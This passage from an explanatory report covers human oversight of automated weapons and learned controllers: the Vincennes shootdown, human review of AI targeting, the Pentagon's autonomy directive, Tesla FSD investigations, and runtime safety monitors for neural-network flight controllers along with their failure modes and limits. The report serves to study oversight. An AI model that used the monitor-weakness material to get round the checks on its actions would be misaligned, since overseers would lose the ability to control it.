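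The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard, intelligence reports had warned of trouble around that weekend, and the aircraft had not answered radio warnings. The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's investigators concluded that stress may have played a major part in the incident, as may crew members unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. They also recommended looking for a better way to display an aircraft's height.

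The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the software's incorrect classification, while the Vincennes crew misread data that had been recorded correctly. Better displays and a calmer crew might have saved Flight 655, but a rule requiring human approval would not have, since the captain did approve the shot.

### How often an alarm is right

As with the collision warning described earlier, even a very accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms when threats are rare. If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile and the classifier mislabels 1% of hostile tracks and 1% of non-hostile ones, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 tracks, so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

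If 1 track in 10 were hostile, the same classifier would raise 9,900 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be correct.

The origin of Patriot's automatic mode helps to explain why it was dangerous in 2003. Hawley traces the mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been at that altitude, and the Army would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot worked in crowded skies at lower altitudes, and in 2003 nearly all the aircraft were friendly because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground.

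A person who reviews the alarms can remove many of the false ones. The table continues the first example, in which 1 track in 1,000 is hostile.

| Reviewer | Hostile tracks approved | Harmless tracks approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Is right 90% of the time | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Is right 99% of the time | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The reviewer who is right 90% of the time also wrongly rejects 10 real threats. The figures in the last two rows assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's label has no basis for disagreeing with it and will tend to behave like the one in the first row. To do better, the reviewer needs another source of information, such as a flight schedule or a radio call, and enough time to use it.

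### How people review AI target recommendations

Armed forces also use AI to suggest targets on the ground for people to approve. The most detailed public account of such reviews comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine in 2024. They described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

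If that is accurate, the check could not have caught most of the mistakes, because a man the system had wrongly marked as a militant would have passed it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to verify each target independently. The officers' accounts are more credible because several of them are similar, but outsiders can't compare them with the military's records.

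The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help find targets. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an opinion essay about the air war on Iran that began in February 2026, puts the early pace at around 500 targets a day. Arquilla converts this to a little under three minutes for each:

(24 × 60)/500 ≈ 2.9 minutes

The calculation assumes that staff handled one target at a time. Ten teams working at once would have had nearly half an hour for each target, and planners may have studied some targets before the war. The figure shows that the staff were under pressure, but nobody measured how long they spent on each target.

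On the first day, a strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab. Arquilla blames AI's use of data from before the school opened, about ten years earlier, and writes that the people who approved the strike did not check recent satellite images. This is a commentator's account, not an official finding. The Pentagon announced an investigation. If this account is correct, the mistake was made when the target was identified, and the reviewers could have caught it only by checking newer data than the AI used.

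In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to judge whether images showed enemies or civilians, then had a robot agree or disagree with them. The robot disagreed at random, but the volunteers changed their answers in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Wrong recommendations also made people less accurate in Rovira's battlefield experiment. Holbrook's volunteers were not trained military staff and no lives were at stake, so people may change their answers more or less often in war. The experiment is still good evidence that a person can make a sound judgment and then give it up because a machine disagrees.

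### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" of weapons. According to Bryant Walker Smith's *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), the phrase's original proponents required at a minimum that, for each attack, a person have adequate information, take a positive action and be accountable for it. A veto alone fails this test, because the attack can proceed without the person acting. A 20-second check of a target's sex arguably fails it too, because the person has too little information.

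The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise these levels of judgment. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so the phrase allows people to approve each shot, veto shots or set limits in advance. A commander might exercise the judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, hours before it finds a target.

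The campaigners argue partly from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. All of these can depend on details that a sensor misses. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, also warns that algorithms may be biased and that nobody may be accountable for unlawful killings. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and restrictions on the rest.

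The military case for automation is about speed, numbers and radio links. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a single Ukrainian or Russian attack drone can need three to six people, and that jamming its radio link usually makes it useless. A drone that can finish its attack without the link is harder to stop. The paper also argues that people won't be able to process the data from thousands of drones fast enough, and that if the United States only deliberates, it cannot learn as quickly as Russia, which is already testing autonomous drones in combat.

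The arguments for and against autonomous weapons are strongest for different targets. Autonomy is easiest to defend when a ship is shooting at incoming missiles, because the targets are machines and there may be no time to approve each shot. It is hardest to defend when the target is a person, who may not be a legitimate target if they are surrendering, wounded or carrying a tool rather than a weapon. Attack drones in Ukraine fall between these cases because they often strike vehicles with people inside.

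Sceptics doubt that requiring human approval achieves much by itself. Hawley recalls that Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, and that officials treated the requirement as satisfied when little more than a "warm body" sat at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that control at the moment of use may be nearly impossible, and that people should exercise it throughout a weapon's life, from the first political decisions to design, testing and training. This would help investigators find out who was responsible for a failure, though it would not help anyone notice a school bus entering the target area.

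Smith worries instead that a rule that treats human control as the safeguard may discourage machines that restrain people, such as a weapon that will not fire at a hospital. Smith suggests that a person and a machine could each be able to block an attack. Aboard the Vincennes, a program that compared the reported descent with the recorded climb might have stopped the launch. But a machine that can block attacks could also leave a crew defenceless if it failed to recognise a real threat. A loud warning that the captain could override would be safer for the crew, though the captain might have ignored it under that much stress.

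### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator once it is switched on. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank possible targets, and it may time the shot, as the Norden bombsight did once the bombardier had set the lever. The operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

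A Pentagon directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that target objects rather than people when defending bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the directive when the Pentagon revised it in 2023, told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

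The directive also requires controls that clearly show what the operator must do and what the system will do. A display that met this standard might have warned the officer in the F-18 case that readying a launcher would fire it.

The senior review does little to prevent hasty approval. If software recommends targets and a person selects among them, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the review, however briefly the person looks. The CSIS analysis proposes expanding the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them, but only if the software can act without further human intervention. A system that needs a person's approval would still be exempt, even if that approval is nearly always given.

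The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update was due in early September, but according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, it had not appeared by late that month.

Military doctrine had already begun to change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that the Pentagon approved without announcing it. The guidance describes current systems as ones where a human starts each action, and future systems as ones where AI starts actions and humans monitor them. Humans would then move from approving actions towards vetoing them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and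 that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes present systems, so it does not contradict the guidance about future ones.

### The talks in Geneva

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

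In 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what an instrument on autonomous weapons might contain, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. IANS reports that the United States and Russia forced several safeguards out of the draft, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Inspectors or courts could have checked compliance with that requirement, though it could not have guaranteed careful reviews.

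The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The convention works by consensus, so even that majority could not start negotiations in Geneva.

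## What changes when the machine's behaviour is learned

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and a machine is harder to predict when nobody explicitly programmed its behaviour. Engineers chose every rule in the C-1 autopilot and in the MD-88's altitude capture, even if pilots did not know them all. Newer machines contain components that learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a useful case for studying how this affects the person in charge, because its owners have supervised it for billions of miles.

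### Learning from recorded driving

Most learned controllers are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, often many millions, called weights. Camera images go in as numbers, and a steering angle or a planned path comes out.

In imitation learning, engineers start with recordings of people driving. For each moment i, a recording contains what the cameras saw, xᵢ, and what the driver did, aᵢ. Training software adjusts the weights w to reduce the average squared difference between the network's output f and the driver's action:

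L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − aᵢ)²

The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect L, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. The network learns to brake for red lights because the drivers in the recordings did, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

This simple version has the same weakness as blending two commands. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steered 10 degrees right. Copying either group gives an average squared error of 200, while driving straight into the obstacle gives 100, so training the network to minimise this error favours the collision. Designers can avoid this by having the network assign probabilities to several possible paths instead of producing a single average.

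Small mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a network makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps and drives for 100 steps. If it recovers at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average. But a mistake may put the car somewhere the recorded drivers never went, such as half out of its lane, where the network has no examples to follow. If it then gets every remaining step wrong, the average is roughly

0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5

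which is fifty times as many. Engineers therefore add examples of drivers recovering from bad positions.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European approval of FSD, describes a network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. People still shape what it learns. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former workers who had labelled examples of good and bad driving in video from Tesla's cars. Tesla's labelling staff in Utah had grown to about 300 before the company launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in 2025.

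### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries different actions, usually in a simulator, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. A program scores the results, and training makes actions that led to high scores more likely. The controller can learn skills that no recording contains.

The designer controls the scoring but not the behaviour that results. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every second it saves and loses 1,000 for a crash. Squeezing into a gap that saves 5 seconds then raises the expected score whenever the chance of a crash is below

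5/1,000 = 0.5%

A designer who thinks one crash in 200 attempts is far too many has to change the penalty and train again. If the simulator made other drivers too polite, the controller would learn to rely on them giving way.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

People often call learned machines non-deterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input. The word covers several different things.

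| Why the behaviour varies | Example | Does exactly the same input give the same output? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Software picks "go" 40% of the time and "wait" 60% | No |
| Timing in the hardware | Processors finish their calculations in a different order | Not always |
| Sensitivity to small changes | A little more glare changes the planned path | Yes |
| An update | The manufacturer installs new weights | Yes, until the next update |

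A designer can remove random sampling by making the system always choose the most probable option. Tesla describes FSD's path as the result of a "continuous probabilistic optimization" and argues that this does not fit rule-based, deterministic regulations. That description does not necessarily mean that FSD picks paths at random, because a calculation can use probabilities and still give the same answer every time.

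Hardware can affect a system's output because computers round numbers. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the last digits can change. A camera image can also arrive late. At 70 mph, a car travels about a metre during a delay of 0.03 seconds, so it is that much further on than the image shows.

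Small differences in what the car senses usually don't matter, but they can when two options are nearly equal. Suppose the car pulls out at a junction whenever a score exceeds 0.5. A passing cloud could raise the score from 0.499 to 0.501 and make the car go instead of wait, even though the junction looks the same to the driver.

A fixed network that does no random sampling, on hardware that always calculates in the same order, is deterministic, so engineers investigating a crash can replay a recording and get the same output each time. This doesn't help the driver, who can't do the calculation. Boeing's engineers could at least work out from MCAS's rules what it would do, but engineers who train a network usually have to run it to find out.

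### The driver no longer sets the machine up

A B-17 pilot set what the C-1 autopilot treated as level, how large a deviation it ignored and, with the Ratio knob, how strongly it corrected. An FSD driver chooses a destination and perhaps a driving style. Even an engineer cannot simply turn down how sharply the car reacts to cyclists, because no single weight in the network corresponds to the Ratio knob.

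Tesla's European application shows how much control has moved to the software. The company asked for exemptions that would let FSD start manoeuvres itself and sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. It also asked that FSD be allowed to start a manoeuvre even when the car had been warning the driver to pay attention. One former worker told Reuters that cars regularly exceeded limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced "Mad Max", a more aggressive driving style that drivers can select. A driver who chooses it knows roughly what to expect, but not how fast the car will go on a given street.

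Removing these settings also prevents some mistakes. An FSD driver can't do the equivalent of engaging an autopilot with one wing low, or forget to reset the gain after speeding up. Drivers plausibly understand a machine less well when they have not set it up, but this is untested. A test would have to compare drivers who tune a controller with drivers who receive one ready-made.

### Red lights and the missing list of modes

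Rushby's model of the MD-88 autopilot let a program check every combination of mode and pilot action. The software around a learned controller still has modes (FSD, for example, is either on or off, and the accelerator overrides its speed), but the network itself may have no list of states to check. A conventional program could have a state called "stopped at a red light" that it is meant to leave only when the light turns green, and engineers could search for any other way out. In a network they may find no such state, so they have to test examples and hope they have included the important ones.

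The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating failures of this kind in an inquiry covering about 2.9 million Teslas. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened the inquiry, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In six reported crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light. At least some of these cars had apparently stopped completely first. Other reports described cars turning into oncoming lanes or trying to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

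Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. The repetition would be hard to explain by random sampling alone, and suggests that something about the junction led the software to the same mistake. It also helped the engineers, because a recurring fault is easier to find.

Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. A rough calculation suggests how little time there might be. A car that pulls away from a red light at 2 metres per second squared covers the first 5 metres in

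√(2 × 5/2) ≈ 2.2 seconds

Drivers in the level 2 takeover experiments took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond. An attentive driver might respond faster, but a driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect it to start moving again.

These reports are reasonable evidence that FSD can surprise its drivers without changing mode. They cannot show that it does so more often than older automation, because most are complaints and nobody has counted how many red lights FSD handled correctly.

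### When the cameras cannot see

FSD relies on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a program to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

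In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the improved detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

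An engineering analysis may or may not lead to a recall, as Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. NHTSA has raised concerns about the warning system but has not yet found a defect.

Drivers using FSD face much the same problem as airline pilots whose automation changes mode by itself. FSD has a normal state and a degraded one, and the driver needs to know which it is in. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Airline pilots often miss visual signs of a mode change, so removing the sound looks unwise. Tesla may have had a good reason, such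 as frequent false alarms that drivers had begun to ignore, and NHTSA asked the company for its evidence.

NHTSA also asked what data Tesla had used to train the detector, which suggests that the detector is a learned component. If so, one learned component assesses whether visibility is good enough for another, using images from the same cameras. A warning helps only if it works when the driving software fails, and glare that prevents the software from detecting a car could also prevent the detector from recognising that visibility is poor.

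### Learning the old version's mistakes

Experience with an autopilot is useful only while the autopilot behaves the same way, and an update can change Tesla's FSD overnight. Suppose one version makes 10 dangerous mistakes in a year of driving, and the driver has learned to catch 8 of them. A new version makes only 6, but in places where the driver doesn't expect them, and the driver catches 2. The number of uncaught mistakes rises from 2 to 4, even though the software makes fewer mistakes overall.

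Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2019 experiment in which people worked with an AI adviser and learned when to reject its advice. An update that made the adviser more accurate could make the team perform worse if the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but the task was not driving, and nobody's safety depended on it.

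The evidence about FSD is indirect and doesn't measure whether drivers make more mistakes after an update. Two former Tesla workers told Reuters that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others. One said that the average distance between driver interventions went "up and down like the stock market". NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use the word "regressions" and asked the company to define it. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked before an update and no longer does.

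Updates can also spread a repair quickly. If Tesla fixes a fault at one junction, it can send the fix to every compatible car. A list of what an update had made worse would help drivers more than a list of new features, but the manufacturer may not know what has become worse.

### Predicting where it will fail

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard they would find it, so they expect trouble in fog and relax at an empty junction. This is a poor way to predict a learned system's failures if the system can handle a busy roundabout and then drive through a red light.

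The visibility crashes are weak evidence of such a mismatch, since people also see badly in fog and glare. But a camera and a person can be dazzled at different times. Reuters describes a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch blinded one of the car's cameras and shut down FSD. The red-light cases are stronger evidence, because an attentive person rarely makes the mistake of stopping and then driving on while the light is still red. Former workers also described FSD failing to stop for school buses and hitting animals without braking, but Reuters did not see those videos, and people also hit animals.

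Few studies have directly tested whether people can predict a learned driving system's errors. In 2018, Sandy Huang and colleagues tried to help people understand learned controllers by showing them the situations where the choice of action mattered most, according to the controller's estimates. People then made better decisions about whether to use a controller and when to take over from it. This suggests that well-chosen examples can teach people something about a learned machine even if nobody can list its rules.

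Specialists also find such machines hard to predict. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers altered what driving networks predicted about nearby vehicles to see whether the networks' own plans changed as expected. In some cases they made the vehicles in front go faster, which should have let the car speed up, but a network trained by imitation kept the same plan. Networks trained by reinforcement learning had difficulty changing lanes. In two cases with another network, the car's plan turned the wrong way after the researchers corrected a wrong prediction about another vehicle. The researchers chose these cases because they were failures, so the cases do not show how often their expectations were wrong.

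A better display might help with "silent" failures, in which the system goes wrong without a warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns interfaces for such failures. One idea in this field is to project the car's planned path onto the windscreen. If the car were about to cross a junction against a red light, the driver could see the path before the car moved. The display would be less useful in fog, because software that had not detected a stopped lorry would draw a clear path through it, and the driver would have to notice the lorry unaided.

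NHTSA has asked Tesla how well owners' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility, and has requested the research behind its answer. The reply was due by 12 August 2026, but the public may not see much of it. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or requests for redaction.

NHTSA's letter also quotes public statements that could mislead owners, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". An owner who believed this would see no reason to take over in fog. In Lee and See's terms, the owner would be wrong about the system's purpose, and months of good performance in clear weather would not correct the mistake.

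### How safe is FSD?

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's count of 830 major collisions with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. In its European application, Tesla compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The rate of major collisions with FSD was 40% to 69% lower, depending on the type of road.

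Comparing types of road separately is important because about 63% of FSD miles were on highways, against 46% of miles driven by hand. Suppose people have 0.1 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.5 on other roads. Their average is

0.46 × 0.1 + 0.54 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32

If the same people did 63% of their driving on highways, it would be

0.63 × 0.1 + 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

Their crash rate falls by more than a fifth without any improvement in their driving.

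Tesla's comparison avoids this error, but a similar one could remain within each type of road. The company acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or how complicated the driving was. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, any crashes that follow count against manual driving.

Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is much weaker. The company claimed that cars using its driver-assistance systems went ten times as far between crashes. Reuters found that it had counted only Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of them less severe. Using airbag crashes for both groups reduced the advantage to about three times. That figure still overstates the advantage, because Tesla's cars were 4.1 years old on average, while the typical American vehicle was 12.8 years old. Tesla defends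 the towing data as the closest match among the federal sources, and considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct.

Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas the government's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's count could therefore leave out a crash in which the driver took over from a bad manoeuvre but could not recover. NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data and labelling led the company to under-report crashes for part of the period the agency studied. Outsiders cannot calculate the rates themselves. Two senators point out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that carmakers do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles their systems drive.

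In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman calls Tesla's November 2025 safety report "marketing puffery". That criticism is fair for the report's comparison with the average driver. The comparison within Tesla's fleet deserves more weight because the differences are large and appear on every type of road, but it measures a person and FSD working together. When a driver prevents a crash by stopping FSD from running a red light, FSD's record improves, so the figures can't show how safe the car would be with nobody watching.

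### Where the driver's job gets easier

A learned controller can handle situations that a list of rules can't, such as edging around a badly parked van, so it hands fewer of them back to the driver. It can also adjust to changes that the C-1's crew had to deal with themselves. For example, a network trained on driving at many speeds can learn how much to steer at each, so nobody has to reset a knob when the car speeds up.

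Tesla reports some signs that drivers benefit from FSD. Automatic emergency braking came on 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with the same safety features, so there were probably fewer close calls. On highways, the car's monitoring system recorded 67% fewer signs of fatigue. Supervising may be less tiring than driving, or tired people may have behaved differently because the car was monitoring them more strictly. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, which weakens both comparisons.

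In another Tesla study, over 90% of drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before FSD changed lanes. Tesla takes this as evidence that the system does not make drivers complacent. But the study used the company's engineering vehicles in Europe, and professional test drivers may watch more carefully than ordinary drivers.

Even so, drivers see few failures to learn from when a system is very reliable. In tests on fixed routes in six European cities, Tesla's FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. At that rate, a driver who went through three roundabouts a day would see a failure about once a month. Most failures would presumably be minor, such as a missed signal, so the driver could go years without seeing a dangerous one.

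## Keeping learned controllers within safe limits

A driver who has gone years without seeing a dangerous failure may not be ready for one, so engineers can add a safety monitor that does not depend on anyone's attention. The monitor is a simple program that tracks a complex controller and replaces its command when a limit is near. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s out of dives, does this for human pilots. The design also suits a neural network, because the monitor needs only the network's command, not an account of how the network produced it.

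### Checking for a way out

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how such monitors work. In an aircraft, the program repeats a cycle like this many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor takes the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and predicts whether a backup controller could still recover if the aircraft followed that command.
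3. If recovery would still be possible, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the backup flies the aircraft until it is safe to return control.

The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

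The backup is usually a manoeuvre that engineers can test thoroughly, such as rolling level and pulling up. It can also be an older design. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the 747's. The simpler one keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Engineers usually can't prove that a neural network will always behave safely, and with a monitor they don't have to. They also don't have to verify the monitor again each time they update the network. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

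### The last safe moment

Suppose a jet must stay above a minimum height, or floor, and is descending at v = 100 metres per second. The backup pulls up at 5 g, which after subtracting gravity leaves about a = 39 metres per second squared to stop the descent. The system takes t = 0.5 seconds to respond, and the jet keeps descending during that time. The height it needs is

vt + v²/2a = 100 × 0.5 + 100²/(2 × 39) ≈ 50 + 128 = 178 metres

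The backup must therefore act at least 178 metres above the floor. This figure comes from the formula for a car's stopping distance, applied vertically. A real jet pulls out along an arc, but at 250 metres per second that adds only about 5 metres.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers that the designer puts in:

| Change to the example | Height needed |
|---|---|
| None | 178 metres |
| The delay is 1 second | 228 metres |
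| Only 30 metres per second squared is available | 217 metres |
| The jet is descending at 200 metres per second | 613 metres |

If the designer assumes a half-second delay but the actual delay is a full second, the pull-up starts only 78 metres above the floor. The jet then passes through the floor while still descending at about 63 metres per second.

A designer could avoid this by making the backup act much earlier, but one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 100 metres per second that is 150 metres, so in the example the backup should act between 328 and 178 metres above the floor.

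A neural network will not switch off a monitor that intervenes too early, but early intervention still has drawbacks. It can prevent an agent from levelling off at 200 metres when the agent could have done so safely, and engineers then learn less about what the agent can do. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe existing monitor designs as overly conservative and add that some could in principle still allow a violation.

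The designer also has to decide when the backup should return control. If it does so as soon as the jet is barely safe, the controller may dive again at once, and control can switch rapidly between the two. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the jet's path is clear of the ground.

### A pilot tries to break the limits

A monitor can also take over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended a pilot's commands with a backup's, and gave the backup a share of

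λ = e^(−βh)

where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. If h is in metres and β is 0.01, the backup has 5% of the authority with 300 metres to spare, 37% with 100 metres and all of it at the limit. A fixed average can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. This formula guards against that by giving the backup full control before the aircraft runs out of room.

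The system was tested in September 2024 on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Over five flights and 14 tests, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The minimum height was set at 18,700 feet, well above the ground. The aircraft stayed within its height and position limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g.

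The tests also showed that the system began to act relatively far above the floor, and that the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against it. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified aircraft, with no wind and a basic model of how the controls respond. The real controls were more complicated, which is why the g-force overshot.

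This is good evidence that a monitor can restrain a determined human pilot, but there is less evidence that one can restrain a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor tested only in simulation, on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly the X-62A.

### What a monitor cannot judge

A monitor can enforce only limits that someone has defined in terms of things it can measure. If an AI agent mistakes an airliner for a bomber and intercepts it, the monitor will pass every command as long as the agent stays above the minimum altitude, within its g limit and at a safe distance. The monitor will also pass a poor tactic, such as turning the wrong way and giving an opponent an easy shot, because it breaks no rule about height or speed.

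Cars are harder to monitor than high-flying jets. A program that stopped a car from running red lights would have to recognise them, which would require camera software much like the software it was checking. The backup is also harder to choose, because a jet can usually climb away from the ground, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

The monitor's own sensors can fail too. If they gave the wrong attitude, the monitor might roll the jet upside down and "pull up" into the ground. For this reason, Auto GCAS does not act if it detects a fault in a system it relies on, but this leaves the pilot without its protection when the instruments are unreliable.

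### AI agents fly the F-16

In early X-62A flights, AI agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems but noted some differences from how the agents had behaved in simulation. A safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong.

In September 2023 the agents flew against a human pilot in a real F-16, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots had an independent way to disengage the AI and never used it during the dogfights. Kohler does not say who won. The programme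 made 21 test flights.

These agents had an advantage that combat pilots lack. James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's later programme, told Aerospace America that they received "perfect" information instead of readings from live sensors.

In April 2026 an agent steered the X-62A into position to intercept a T-38 jet, using a live infrared sensor pod to track it. This is less demanding than winning a fight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) shows a squadron commander and the school's research director leaving for one of the missions. It is unclear from the official accounts who could disconnect the agent, though presumably a pilot could, as in 2023.

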